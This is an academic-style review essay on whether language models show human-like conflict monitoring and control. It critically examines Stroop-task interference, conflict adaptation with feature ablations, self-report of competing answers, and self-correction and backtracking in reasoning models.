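In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied self-report when two answers do compete. They were testing another of Butlin and colleagues' consciousness indicators, which requires a system to update its beliefs in response to monitoring its own thinking. A typical prompt made a false claim about who manufactured a car, then asked who made it. Other prompts contained a pronoun that could refer to either of two people or things.

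They first measured how strongly each answer was present while the model wrote out its reasoning. To do this, they copied an activation vector into a separate run of the model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that followed named the answer, they counted the answer as present in that vector. They repeated this across many layers and positions:

dominance = vectors in which the answer was present / vectors tested

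If an answer were present in 8 of 20 vectors, its dominance would be 0.4. Dominance is related to what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the answer the model hadn't chosen, the gap between the two answers' logits moved in the expected direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task. The same result would occur if the model simply favored the stronger answer, without reading its own signals.

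They then converted each answer's dominance into a label of low, medium or high. They gave the model 30 labelled questions and asked it to label new ones, without explaining the labels. Chance accuracy was 33%. Gemma-3-27B scored 42% to 48% on factual questions and 39% to 43% on pronouns. Llama-3.3-70B scored 46% to 54% on factual questions but only 34% to 35% on pronouns.

The wording of the prompts could explain at least part of this accuracy. In Gemma, stating a false answer as fact rather than mentioning the same word neutrally changed the difference in dominance between the two answers by 0.69. A model could therefore do better than chance by detecting whether the prompt asserted something. Testing a different model on the same examples would show how much of the accuracy depends on the text.

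The labels also came from earlier runs, in which the model had reasoned about the question. In the labelling task it gave only a number, so the state the label described had not yet occurred in that run. The task therefore called for predicting how the question would affect the model's reasoning, which is different from reading a current state.

To test whether Gemma was simply matching patterns, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a representation of the false answer without changing the text. On factual questions, the share of "high" labels for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%, while the share for the correct answer fell from 35% to 23%. The labels therefore depend on internal activations as well as on the text. But an injected answer may act much like a stronger mention of that answer in the prompt, so the model could still be applying a pattern it learned from the examples.

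Even if the models do read these activations, they report the strength of one answer at a time, while conflict depends on the strengths of both answers. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues already have both values for each question, so they could base the labels on the product of the two, as in the energy measure, and test whether models learn to report it.

The three views predict different results for such an experiment. If the reports followed the product only for the kinds of answers in the examples, the deflationary view could explain them by those particular answers. Transfer to new kinds of answers under fixed wording would be evidence that the network computes a general measure of conflict. Under the strict view, there would then also have to be a component whose removal ended the reports but left both answers active. Under the functional view, the mechanism could be distributed, as long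 as the same signal also changed how the model weighed the two answers.

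## Stroop tasks and adjustment after conflict

If conflict changes how a model weighs two answers, the change should show in its later answers, as conflict adaptation does in people. Researchers have given language models versions of the Stroop and flanker tasks. Most of these studies measured only interference, which would occur even if conflict did not change how the model weighs the answers. One study also looked for an adjustment after conflict.

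### Interference in images

Vision-language models can do the Stroop task in its original form because they accept images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 of these models on 4,410 questions. Some images contained coloured words or rows of symbols. Others looked like photographs, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard", or a giraffe in the ocean with a question about where giraffes live. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Cognitive Control Vision Language Models* (2025), covered 108 models and 2,220 trials.

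In the standard tasks, average accuracy fell from 85.2% on congruent trials to 56.7% on incongruent trials. In the harder "squared" tasks, which add a second conflict, it fell from 63.4% to 29.7%. Larger models did about equally well on both kinds of trial in the standard tasks. In the squared tasks, small models performed at chance on both kinds, while larger models were above chance on congruent trials and below chance on incongruent trials.

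Wang and colleagues compare this with people who have to respond at a set moment. People guess when they have very little time, follow the misleading feature when they have slightly more, and answer correctly when they have enough. In this comparison, model size corresponds to processing time. The researchers conclude that human-like control emerges as models grow, and that the drop below chance shows real conflict processing rather than a shortcut.

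The drop shows that the misleading feature influenced the answers, since a model that guessed would stay near chance. But it doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a model that always read the word would show an extreme version of the same pattern, with every congruent trial right and every incongruent trial wrong. The comparison between size and time is also loose, because a person who takes longer uses the same brain, whereas a larger model is a different network. These results don't show that a model used more computation on a trial because it contained conflict.

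Errors on incongruent trials don't always come from competition, either. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) used 59 colour names, including "Glaucous" and "Verdigris". Three models named fewer than 12% of these colours correctly on patches with no text, although two of them named 91% to 100% of 11 basic colours. If a model can't name the ink colour, the word has no correct answer to compete with. The best prompting method still left Stroop errors on 4.0% of the easier images and 12.5% of the harder ones, but it isn't clear how many of those errors involved two active answers.

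### Interference in text

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with published data from people on 13 psychological tasks. In its Stroop task for models, a written colour label replaces the ink, and the model has to name the label and ignore the word. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones. The accuracy of people, who saw real colours, fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%.

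As expected, most of the models' errors consisted of giving the distracting word, which they did on 37.6% of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2% for people. Part of this difference may come from the change of format, since a label and a word are both text and only the instructions show which one matters.

Interference was smaller in the largest models. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, interference exceeded the human effect by an average of 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.1 to 14.2. However, Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across the whole set, and they didn't test any closed models.

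Their flanker results are harder to interpret. Conflict raised the models' error rate by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Among the 18 models that beat chance on congruent rows, interference exceeded the human effect by 31.9 points. Excluding the other models makes sense, because a model that guesses on congruent rows can't get much worse on incongruent ones. But a model that always names the flankers would also pass this check, and it would fail every incongruent row without any competition between answers. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used strings of five to eleven letters, where a model also has to locate the middle letter before it can ignore the others.

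Interference can occur even when the answer is right. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave familiar words temporary meanings. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor", with "forest" as the correct answer and "hospital" as the distractor. Control prompts gave the same definition to a neutral word, such as "class". The measures were

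preference = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

interference = preference with the neutral word − preference with "doctor"

In a small Gemma model, the preference averaged 16.64 over six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so interference was 8.61. These are natural logarithms, so even with "doctor" the model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". A test that counted only right and wrong answers would have missed the effect.

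Average interference was positive in all 11 models, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. It was generally larger when the model had a stronger ordinary preference for the distractor, as expected if answers compete by strength. This relation disappeared when words were redefined as their opposites, such as "small" to mean "big".

For those opposites, Wang also copied activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt in five small models. Copying them at the defined word, its new meaning and the word in the question restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference for the correct answer. When the activation for the new meaning came from an unrelated item, the distractor's logit still fell, but the correct answer lost so much support that the preference recovered less. Interference can therefore come from weaker support for the correct answer as well as stronger support for the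 distractor, so its size doesn't directly measure conflict.

### Commercial models and long lists

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave commercial models images with lists of coloured words. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, OpenAI's GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colours correctly in lists of five mismatched words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. Those three models date from 2025, and it isn't clear that anyone has published Stroop results for their successors.

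List length alone doesn't explain the collapse. In Dolan (2026), *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, Patel says that accuracy was nearly perfect when strings of Xs replaced the words. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes "a failure to up-regulate control adaptively under rising interference". Dolan gives lower accuracies for the long mismatched lists than the journal's press release does.

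The failure is more striking under the 2001 theory, which predicts that in a list made up only of mismatched words, each word should produce conflict and keep control high for the next one. Interference should therefore stay steady or shrink as the list goes on. Measuring accuracy at each position in the list would test this directly, because the averages can't show whether the errors came early or late.

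The models did even worse on lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, with accuracy near zero on the mismatched ones. This resembles the human finding that interference is larger when mismatched trials are rarer. But a simpler explanation is that the models may be continuing a pattern in their own output. When the word and ink color match, the correct answer is also the word, so the earlier answers look like reading aloud. Researchers could test this by replacing some of those answers and measuring the effect on the next one.

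Patel also told Dolan that some models solve the task perfectly when they write and run code. He regards this as avoiding the conflict, which is right if the aim is to measure how well a model suppresses the written word. But if conflict in the image prompted the model to switch to code, the switch could be a form of control. The models were inconsistent about when they used code, and nobody seems to have tested whether conflict makes them more likely to do so.

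Commercial models show much less interference on some other tasks. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) adapted a test of gender associations. Models had to match words, such as ones about careers or family, to one of two pairs, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". In the incongruent half of the test, the pairs went against the stereotype. Accuracy in that half was 8.6 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.7 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5 showed no detectable difference. Training against gender stereotypes could explain such a result even if the models have no general ability to handle conflict, and GPT-5 still did badly on long Stroop lists.

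### Two coloured words in one image

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, tested for adjustment after conflict. Each image contained two colour words, either side by side or one above the other. Hu instructed the model to name both ink colours in order and not to read the words. Hu then compared the log probability of the correct second colour after a congruent first word with that after an incongruent one. The second word was incongruent in both cases.

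Hu used six colours, and no colour appeared in both words of an image, whether as ink or meaning. This avoids the repetition confound from the human experiments. For each arrangement, it gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 images with a congruent first word and 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 with an incongruent one.

In 12 of 13 open models, the correct second colour had a higher probability after an incongruent first word, whichever way Hu arranged the words. If each model were equally likely to show this pattern or the opposite one, at least 12 would show it only about 0.2% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the models come from four families and so aren't independent.

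The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Hu suspects that the task was too easy for it, because its accuracy was 100%. An easy task should shrink the effect, but it doesn't obviously explain a reversal. The 32-billion-parameter model from the same family also had 100% accuracy and still showed the usual pattern.

Hu acknowledges that conflict in the first word may simply clarify the task. If the first word is BLUE in blue ink, the answer "blue" is correct whether the task is to name the ink or to read the word. If the first word is RED in blue ink, "blue" is correct only for naming the ink, so the first answer becomes an example of what to do with the second word. The second answer could therefore improve even if nothing in the network measured conflict. The explicit instructions make this explanation less likely, but some models still made the error of reading the word instead of naming the ink.

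The timing also differs from the human experiments. People finish one trial before the next begins, whereas these models received both words before they gave either answer, so the second word could affect the first answer. Researchers could check this with Hu's images by taking those with an incongruent first word and comparing the first answers when the second word was congruent and when it was incongruent. If a second conflict also improved the first answer, the benefit would come from the amount of conflict in the image and not from adjustment after a conflict.

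### The feature group in layers 24 and 25

To find a mechanism, Hu examined one model, InternVL 3.5 4B, with transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoders that SPARE uses. They came from the language model on which InternVL builds, so they may fit the later model imperfectly. For every feature, Hu calculated

difference = average activity after an incongruent word − average activity after a congruent word

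The second word was again incongruent in both cases. Hu then grouped features that tended to be active together and found a group in layers 24 and 25 that was more active after an incongruent first word. When this group was set to zero, the model much more often gave the second word instead of its ink color.

| First word | Stroop errors before ablation | After ablation | Increase in points | Ratio |
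|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% | 41.7 | 3.4 |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% | 18.3 | 8.3 |

The error rate rises by more percentage points after a congruent word, but by a larger ratio after an incongruent one, where the model initially made very few errors. Citing only one of these measures as evidence of where the group matters more would be misleading.

The gap between the two rows is more informative. Removing the group widened the gap from 15.0 to 38.4 points, whereas it should have made the rows alike if the group carried the adjustment from the first word to the second. Odds are a fairer comparison when some error rates are close to zero, and on that measure the adjustment weakened. Before the ablation, the odds of an error were 8.3 times as high after a congruent word as after an incongruent one. After the ablation, they were 5.5 times as high. Most of the effect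 survived, so it must depend largely on something else in the network.

The conference abstract for *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* calls the group "causally necessary" for resolving conflict. That claim is too strong, because without the group the model still avoided a Stroop error on 79% of the trials that followed an incongruent word.

It is also uncertain whether the group of features deals with conflict at all. The ablation had little effect on congruent trials, but those trials can't reveal damage to colour naming, because reading the word also gives the right answer. After the ablation, the model sometimes repeated "ink" in place of the second colour, which it had never done before. The features are active in many kinds of text and have no clear interpretation. Hu reports no comparison with random features of similar activity, which would show whether any disturbance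 of this size has the same effect. Testing the model on coloured strings of Xs would show whether it could still name colours when no word competed.

### Monitor, control or accumulated context

The 2001 theory predicts that a conflict monitor, the anterior cingulate, will be less active on an incongruent trial that follows another incongruent trial, but this group of features is more active there. Hu selected the features by that same difference, so the direction is partly a result of the method. The search could pick up any feature that was more active after an incongruent first word, whether the feature reflected control or a running total of the conflict in the image.

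Hu's comparison can't separate those two, but the full set of images could. The table shows how active each kind of signal should be when the model gives its second answer.

| Kind of signal | Both congruent | Congruent, then incongruent | Incongruent, then congruent | Both incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict monitor | low | highest | low | intermediate |
| Control set by the first word | low | low | high | high |
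| Total conflict in the image | none | one word | one word | two words |

Images with an incongruent word followed by a congruent one best distinguish between two explanations of the group's activity. If the group reflects control set by the first word, it should be as active on these images as on those with two incongruent words. If it adds up conflict, it should be only as active as when the order is reversed.

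The ablation counts against the idea that the group only carries control over from the first word. It raised errors by 41.7 points after a congruent word, when there was no earlier conflict to strengthen control. The group more plausibly supports colour naming in general, like the colour-naming unit in the 2001 Stroop model. An earlier conflict might strengthen that support, but the total-conflict explanation fits the recorded activity equally well.

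### An experiment with separate trials

A better experiment would show one word at a time and have the model answer before the next image arrived. Trials could alternate between two pairs of colours, say red and blue, then green and yellow, so that no word or ink colour would repeat from one trial to the next. Each word could appear equally often in both ink colours of its pair, so the word wouldn't predict the answer.

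To deal with Hu's confound, researchers could begin every sequence with several incongruent practice trials and their correct answers. The model would then have clear examples of the task in all conditions, and only the trial just before the test would differ. If the effect disappeared with practice, it probably came from the model learning what the task required. If interference still depended on the trial just before the test, that explanation would be much weaker.

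Researchers could also test whether the effect depends on the model attending back to the earlier image. The correct answer is "blue" for both BLUE in blue ink and RED in blue ink, so the text can be identical after a congruent and an incongruent trial. Only the image and the activations computed from it differ. If later attention to the image were blocked, the only differences still available to the model would be in the cached activations at the answer and any tokens after it. If the next trial still showed less interference after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one, those activations must contain some trace of the conflict.

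Researchers should search for a monitor and for control separately. In half the trials, they could look for features that are more active on incongruent trials than on congruent ones, but less so when the previous trial was also incongruent. In the other half, they could replace these features' values with values from a congruent trial just after the model's first answer, so that the answer itself stays the same. If the features drive an adjustment, interference on the next trial should rise, while changing random features by the same amount should have little effect.

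The task could also change between trials. *Influence of homophone processing during auditory language comprehension on executive control processes* describes experiments in which people coped better with difficult sentences after an incongruent Stroop trial. For a model, the second task could be one of Wang's questions about redefined words. Learning to name ink instead of reading words doesn't directly help a model decide whether "doctor" means "forest", so if it answered better after an incongruent Stroop trial, it would be hard to argue that the trial had only clarified the task. If the benefit didn't transfer, the model might still have a narrower form of control, since Blais and colleagues found that some human adjustments apply only to particular items.

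### Control and persistence

In Hu's behavioural result, the word had less influence on the second answer after a conflict, as we would expect from control. The result doesn't pass the control test, because no one has identified a conflict signal in these models that causes the change, and the feature group probably supports colour naming whether or not a conflict came first.

There is even less evidence that any adjustment lasts after the conflict. In Hu's images, both conflicts are present from the start, so the second answer could improve without any lasting effect from the first conflict. The long lists are evidence against a lasting adjustment strong enough to keep accuracy up. A weaker one is still possible, because each reading error the model prints could encourage another, which might hide any benefit from earlier conflict.

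## Self-correction in reasoning models

A reasoning model can write thousands of words before its final answer, so an early conflict has much more time to affect later steps than one in an image with two coloured words. These models sometimes reverse an answer partway through, often after writing "Wait". One possible explanation, from the 2001 theory, is that two answers competed and the competition strengthened control. But a model could also write "Wait" because it detected a mistake in its text, or because it learned in training to write the word at certain points.

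### Training models to backtrack

In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that language models can fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, as Guo, Qin and colleagues note in *AhaPro* (2026). Also in 2024, Tyen and colleagues found that models couldn't locate errors in a piece of reasoning but could fix them when given their location. Models therefore seem to have failed at self-correction more because they couldn't find their errors than because they couldn't fix them.

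Developers then trained models to correct themselves. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev et al., 2026) lists SCoRe and DeepSeek-R1 among the systems that learned this through reinforcement learning. If training rewards right answers, and attempts with reversals reach them more often, the model learns to write more reversals. The reward doesn't specify what should trigger a reversal, so a model can learn to use any cue that tends to accompany mistakes.

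In Beresnev and colleagues' own experiments, the cue is known. One task is a kind of maze in which the model sees only the exits from its current position, so a move that looks fine can lead to a dead end several steps later. A checking program turned failed routes into training examples that showed the model which earlier point to return to. A very small model trained this way had a success rate 72.7 percentage points higher than one trained only on successful routes.

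The model in this task can backtrack because the text shows a dead end, even if no second answer is active, so backtracking alone is poor evidence that answers were competing.

### How often corrections help

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer. Most came from small models that they had trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a shift from one strategy to a different one. Only 6.3% did.

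In the smallest model, accuracy was 2.6% for traces with a shift and 16.4% for those without, but this comparison is misleading because about five in six shifts came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without a shift. On maths alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. On crosswords, accuracy was higher with a shift (20.1% against 9.6%), but shifts were rare and the difference was not reliable once the analysis controlled for the clue.

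Comparing attempts at the same maths problem reduces the accuracy gap from 18 points to about 8, so much of the original gap arose because the model changed strategy more often on hard problems. The remaining 8 points don't show that changing strategy did harm. A model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly, so attempts with a change could be less accurate on average even if the change improved their chances.

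Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, used a looser definition of backtracking and found it in most traces. They collected 6,000 traces from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. The same model then scored each line of the traces by how strongly that line reconsidered or withdrew earlier work. At a moderate score threshold, 77% to 84% of correct traces contained at least one backtrack, compared with about 98% of wrong ones.

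The timing of backtracks differed more between correct and wrong traces. In the last 5% of a trace, a line was roughly five times as likely to be a backtrack if the final answer was wrong. Wrong traces also averaged three or four clusters of backtracks, compared with little more than one in correct traces. Two backtracks belonged to the same cluster if they began within 500 words of each other. The same general pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

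The first moderate backtrack came at a median of about 2,100 to 2,500 words in correct traces and 3,500 in wrong ones. Rezazadeh and Davoodi read this as a sign that early, isolated repairs are compatible with success. That seems right, but correct traces are also shorter, so events in them tend to come earlier. Hard problems also probably cause both wrong answers and late clusters. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would show how far the clusters predict failure beyond the effect of problem difficulty.

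The models in these studies corrected themselves unprompted, but an experimenter can also prompt a correction. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran their models a second time on each question with an added sentence telling them to reconsider, accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The cue turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones.

However, the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about the same share of its right answers to wrong ones. There was a net gain because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Some changes in both directions are random variation between two attempts, but a model that could tell which of its answers were wrong should have kept more of the right ones.

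The gains were larger for the fifth of answers with the highest entropy, so software could measure entropy and prompt the model for a second attempt only when it is high. The monitoring would then happen in the software rather than the model, as it does in the systems that pass uncertain questions to a larger model.

### Conflicts that models notice but don't resolve

AhaPro tests what happens after a model detects an inconsistency. Guo and colleagues gave 11 recent models 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase through pictures and the shape, position or sound of written characters. They divided each trace into steps and recorded the current answer, the clues the model had used, and whether those clues supported the answer.

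In this work, "conflict" means that the model writes that a clue contradicts its current answer. This is a later stage than conflict in the 2001 theory, because the model has already put the problem into words. The benchmark is therefore a useful test of control, because a model that fails to revise its answer has already detected the contradiction.

Depending on the model, between 33% and 67% of the traces with a stated conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 it found. The differences between models are hard to interpret because the recorded reasoning averaged 154 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.5 and more than 19,000 for Kimi K3. A short record could leave out most of the conflicts a model noticed.

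These failures may occur because the earlier reasoning keeps biasing the model toward its first answer. Guo and colleagues tested this in two Qwen models at points where the model had noticed a conflict but still held a wrong answer. They either kept the earlier reasoning or replaced it with a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

| Model | Kept the wrong answer, with its earlier reasoning | Kept it, with the summary only | Reached the right answer, with its earlier reasoning | Reached it, with the summary only |
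|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | 56.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | 47.7% | 9.1% | 11.4% | 15.9% |

Without their earlier reasoning, the models changed the wrong answer much more often, but usually to another wrong answer. One model gained only five right answers, and the other gained two. Removing the reasoning also caused more errors in cases where the model had been right. The earlier reasoning seems to make the model more likely to keep its answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

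This is close to the opposite of conflict adaptation, because the model states the conflict and the first answer often keeps its influence anyway.

### Errors inserted into the reasoning

Researchers rarely know where a model's own reasoning first went wrong. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inserting the error themselves. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the first few steps of a solution, ending in a wrong calculation such as 3 + 4 = 6. The researchers put these steps at the start of another model's reasoning, as if that model had written them, and let it continue.

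The models tested were Qwen3-4B and three "R1" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Each model writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then a final answer for the user. It can therefore correct an error either in the reasoning or in the final answer.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the R1 models corrected the error within their reasoning in less than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, they reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within its reasoning in 42.7% of cases, and in another 20.1% it gave the right final answer after reasoning to a wrong conclusion. On harder maths problems, it corrected 81.9% of the errors within its reasoning.

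In one example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. After the inserted error, the R1 model calculates in its reasoning that she uses six eggs and earns $20. In its final answer, it adds 3 + 4 to get 7, finds that nine eggs are left to sell, and gives the correct $18 without mentioning the earlier mistake.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the model silently detected the error. A simpler explanation is possible, because the final answer is a short written solution in which the model does the addition again. Adding 3 and 4 is easy, so a fresh attempt will usually be right whether or not the model detected the first error.

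The researchers tried to rule out recalculation by hiding the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from. In the largest R1 model, the rate of silent corrections fell only from 74.0% to 66.8%. But in the duck problem, the faulty reasoning still gives the number of eggs laid, eaten and used for baking, which is all the model needs to solve the problem again. In another test, the researchers made the final answer begin with a phrase about relying on the reasoning above. The rate fell to 62.6%, which shows the phrase didn't stop the model from recalculating.

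A third variation fits the simpler explanation rather well. When the researchers ended the reasoning right after the wrong sum, Qwen3-4B gave the right final answer in 80.5% of cases. The model had no wrong conclusion to copy and could recalculate everything. The researchers did convincingly rule out memorised answers, since the effect remained on newly written problems with different numbers.

Silent correction is much rarer when the mistakes are the model's own. On ordinary GSM8K problems, models corrected only about 5% to 11% of their own wrong conclusions in the final answer. The inserted errors were mostly in sums that the models can do, whereas their own errors probably came more often from misunderstanding the problem, which a second attempt would repeat.

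According to the conflict account, a person who doesn't know the correct response has no competing response that would reveal an error. A model that misreads a problem may also lack a correct answer that competes with its wrong one.

### A direction for disagreement

Phan and colleagues then looked at activations while the model wrote its final answer. They compared ordinary runs, where the reasoning and the answer were both right, with runs where the model silently corrected an inserted error. A linear probe separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 99.6%.

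The probe could be detecting only that the reasoning contained an error. To check this, Phan and colleagues applied it to runs with an inserted error that the model failed to correct. The probe labelled 64% to 68% of these runs as corrected, compared with at least 98% of the runs in which the model did correct the error. Phan and colleagues treat 64% to 68% as close to a 50% chance level and conclude that the probe detects correction. However, a probe that detected only correction should have labelled none of the uncorrected runs as corrected, and one that detected only errors should have labelled all of them. The result is in between, so the probe seems to respond partly to correction and partly to the error.

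A new probe, trained only on runs with an inserted error, also separated corrected from uncorrected runs, with an AUROC of 89% to 99% on GSM8K. This removes the first confound but leaves another, because a corrected answer contradicts the reasoning above it, while an uncorrected one usually repeats it. The activations are also averaged over the whole answer, when the model is already writing the correction, so they can't show what started it. It would be better to examine activations at the marker that ends the reasoning, before the answer begins.

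A "critique vector" was computed by taking the average activations of silently corrected runs and subtracting those of ordinary runs. Applying the model's final scoring step to this vector shows which words it promotes. In Qwen3-4B these included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually", and in the largest R1 model they included "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase for "but actually". The vector is therefore at least somewhat related to disagreement, even though it came from answers in which the model never acknowledged a mistake.

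Adding the vector made the models better at finding errors in other solutions, and subtracting it made them worse. On ProcessBench, where a model has to identify the first wrong step of a maths solution, overall accuracy rose by about 2 points with the vector added and fell by 1.5 to 4 points with it subtracted. The effect was much larger on problems with inserted errors, where adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to almost 90% and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. As a control, the researchers used the model's input vector for the word "wrong", which had small and inconsistent effects. Middle layers may represent meanings quite differently from the input, so a random vector of equal size would have been a useful second control.

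The evidence that the vector improves ordinary problem-solving is weaker. Adding it slightly lowered accuracy in two of the model-benchmark combinations, and most of the gains on AIME amount to one problem out of 30. The largest gain on GSM8K was for Qwen3-4B, from 57.7% to 62.9%, but the same model solved about 96% of those problems in another of the experiments, so something in the steering setup may have been lowering its accuracy even without the vector.

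The steering results show that later layers respond to this direction, but not what determines its value without steering. That value could reflect how strongly "$20" and "$18" compete, whether a line in the text is false, or the model's general tendency to contradict earlier text.

### Reversals in models that think without words

If a model corrects itself without writing out its reasoning, the correction can't come from a habit of writing "wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn-0125, which runs the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Each pass takes the previous pass's output as its input, so late layers can affect earlier ones within a single token, unlike in an ordinary transformer.

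The model's training also allows it to stop after any number of passes, so researchers can see which answer it would give after each pass. Cui and Ye tested it on 260 questions, each with four possible answers, and ran 30 passes per question. They counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three passes in a row, another then led for at least three, and the second became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and later changed to "echinoderm".

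In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option whose meaning was closest to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a 25% chance level for four options. But the figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so either the model never abandoned a correct answer, or the figures exclude such cases and chance is 33%. The result is well above chance either way, and it suggests that the model starts with a superficial match and then moves away from it.

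Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal, but it isn't clear whether this means 34 percentage points or a relative difference. The new answer in a reversal is by definition the final one, and it was correct 52% of the time. If the gap were 34 points, accuracy without a reversal would be about 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options. A relative difference is more plausible, since it would put that accuracy at about 39%.

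Neither reading shows that reversing caused the higher accuracy, because the questions that led to reversals could have differed from the others. A fairer comparison would be to stop the model just before each reversal, record its answer at that point, and compare it with the final answer, including any cases where the model switched away from a correct answer.

Cui and Ye also varied the competition directly. When the wrong options were plausible, the model took 54% more passes to settle than when they were obviously unrelated to the question. (They also describe this as a 54% reduction for the easy options, but the same figures imply about 35%.) This is good evidence that rival answers affect how long the model takes. The effect could occur without a monitor, because closely matched answers would also take longer to separate in the contest of strengths described earlier.

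*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes reversals in a model that fills in a whole block of text over several steps and can revise early words after working out later ones. When a prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, the model first favoured 9, then finished the calculation and changed the answer to 8. In other cases it settled on an answer too soon and couldn't easily change it. One suggestion is that correction depends on the model staying uncertain about the answer until the reasoning is complete. If so, a second answer has to stay available, but the model doesn't have to measure the competition between the two.

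### What happens just before "wait"

In models that reason in words, a conflict that triggers a correction should be detectable before the correction begins. The evidence from entropy is mixed. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that each standard deviation increase in a trace's entropy was associated with about twice the odds of a shift on crosswords, but 0.58 times the odds on maths. But they averaged entropy over the whole trace, so a brief rise just before a shift would hardly affect the result.

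Entropy at single tokens can be hard to interpret. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that entropy often rose sharply at words such as "for", "since" and "given", and interpreted this as hesitation between lines of thought. But a sentence can continue in many ways at these words, so the rises could reflect a choice of wording. A useful test would compare entropy at "wait" with entropy at other words that can begin a sentence.

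*Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer through the reasoning. That probability tends to jump at some point, and "wait" often appears nearby. The model is usually still exploring alternatives when "wait" comes before the jump, and double-checking an answer it has already reached when "wait" comes after. Competition between answers could explain the first kind of "wait", but it explains the second poorly if one answer is already well ahead.

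In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) broke the activations after layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter R1 model into 32,768 features, using a variant of the sparse autoencoder trained jointly on this model and its base model. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the probability of "wait" at the position just before the word, and kept the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

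Many features that raised the probability of "wait" seemed to do little else. Strengthening them made the model write "wait" repeatedly, and reversing them made the word disappear. Some features that lowered the probability made the model return to an earlier step, recall loosely related facts or wrap up its answer.

The researchers also strengthened four features, one at a time, while the model worked on 100 maths problems. Its responses became 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed close to the original 81% for three features and fell to 61% for the fourth, the only one from the group that promoted "wait". So features that change how a model reconsiders don't necessarily help it correct its mistakes.

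Troitskii and colleagues selected features for their effect on one word and didn't test whether two answers were active when the features were. The features could carry a conflict signal to the output, or they could simply respond to the end of a calculation. Comparing their activity on problems with one plausible answer and problems with two would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Rivalry, error detection or habit

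The three possible triggers for self-correction are hard to separate because an inserted error can introduce all of them at once. If "3 + 4 = 6" is inserted into a model's reasoning, the text supports 6 while the model's own arithmetic supports 7, so two answers compete. The statement is also false, and the end of a calculation is a natural place to write "let me double-check".

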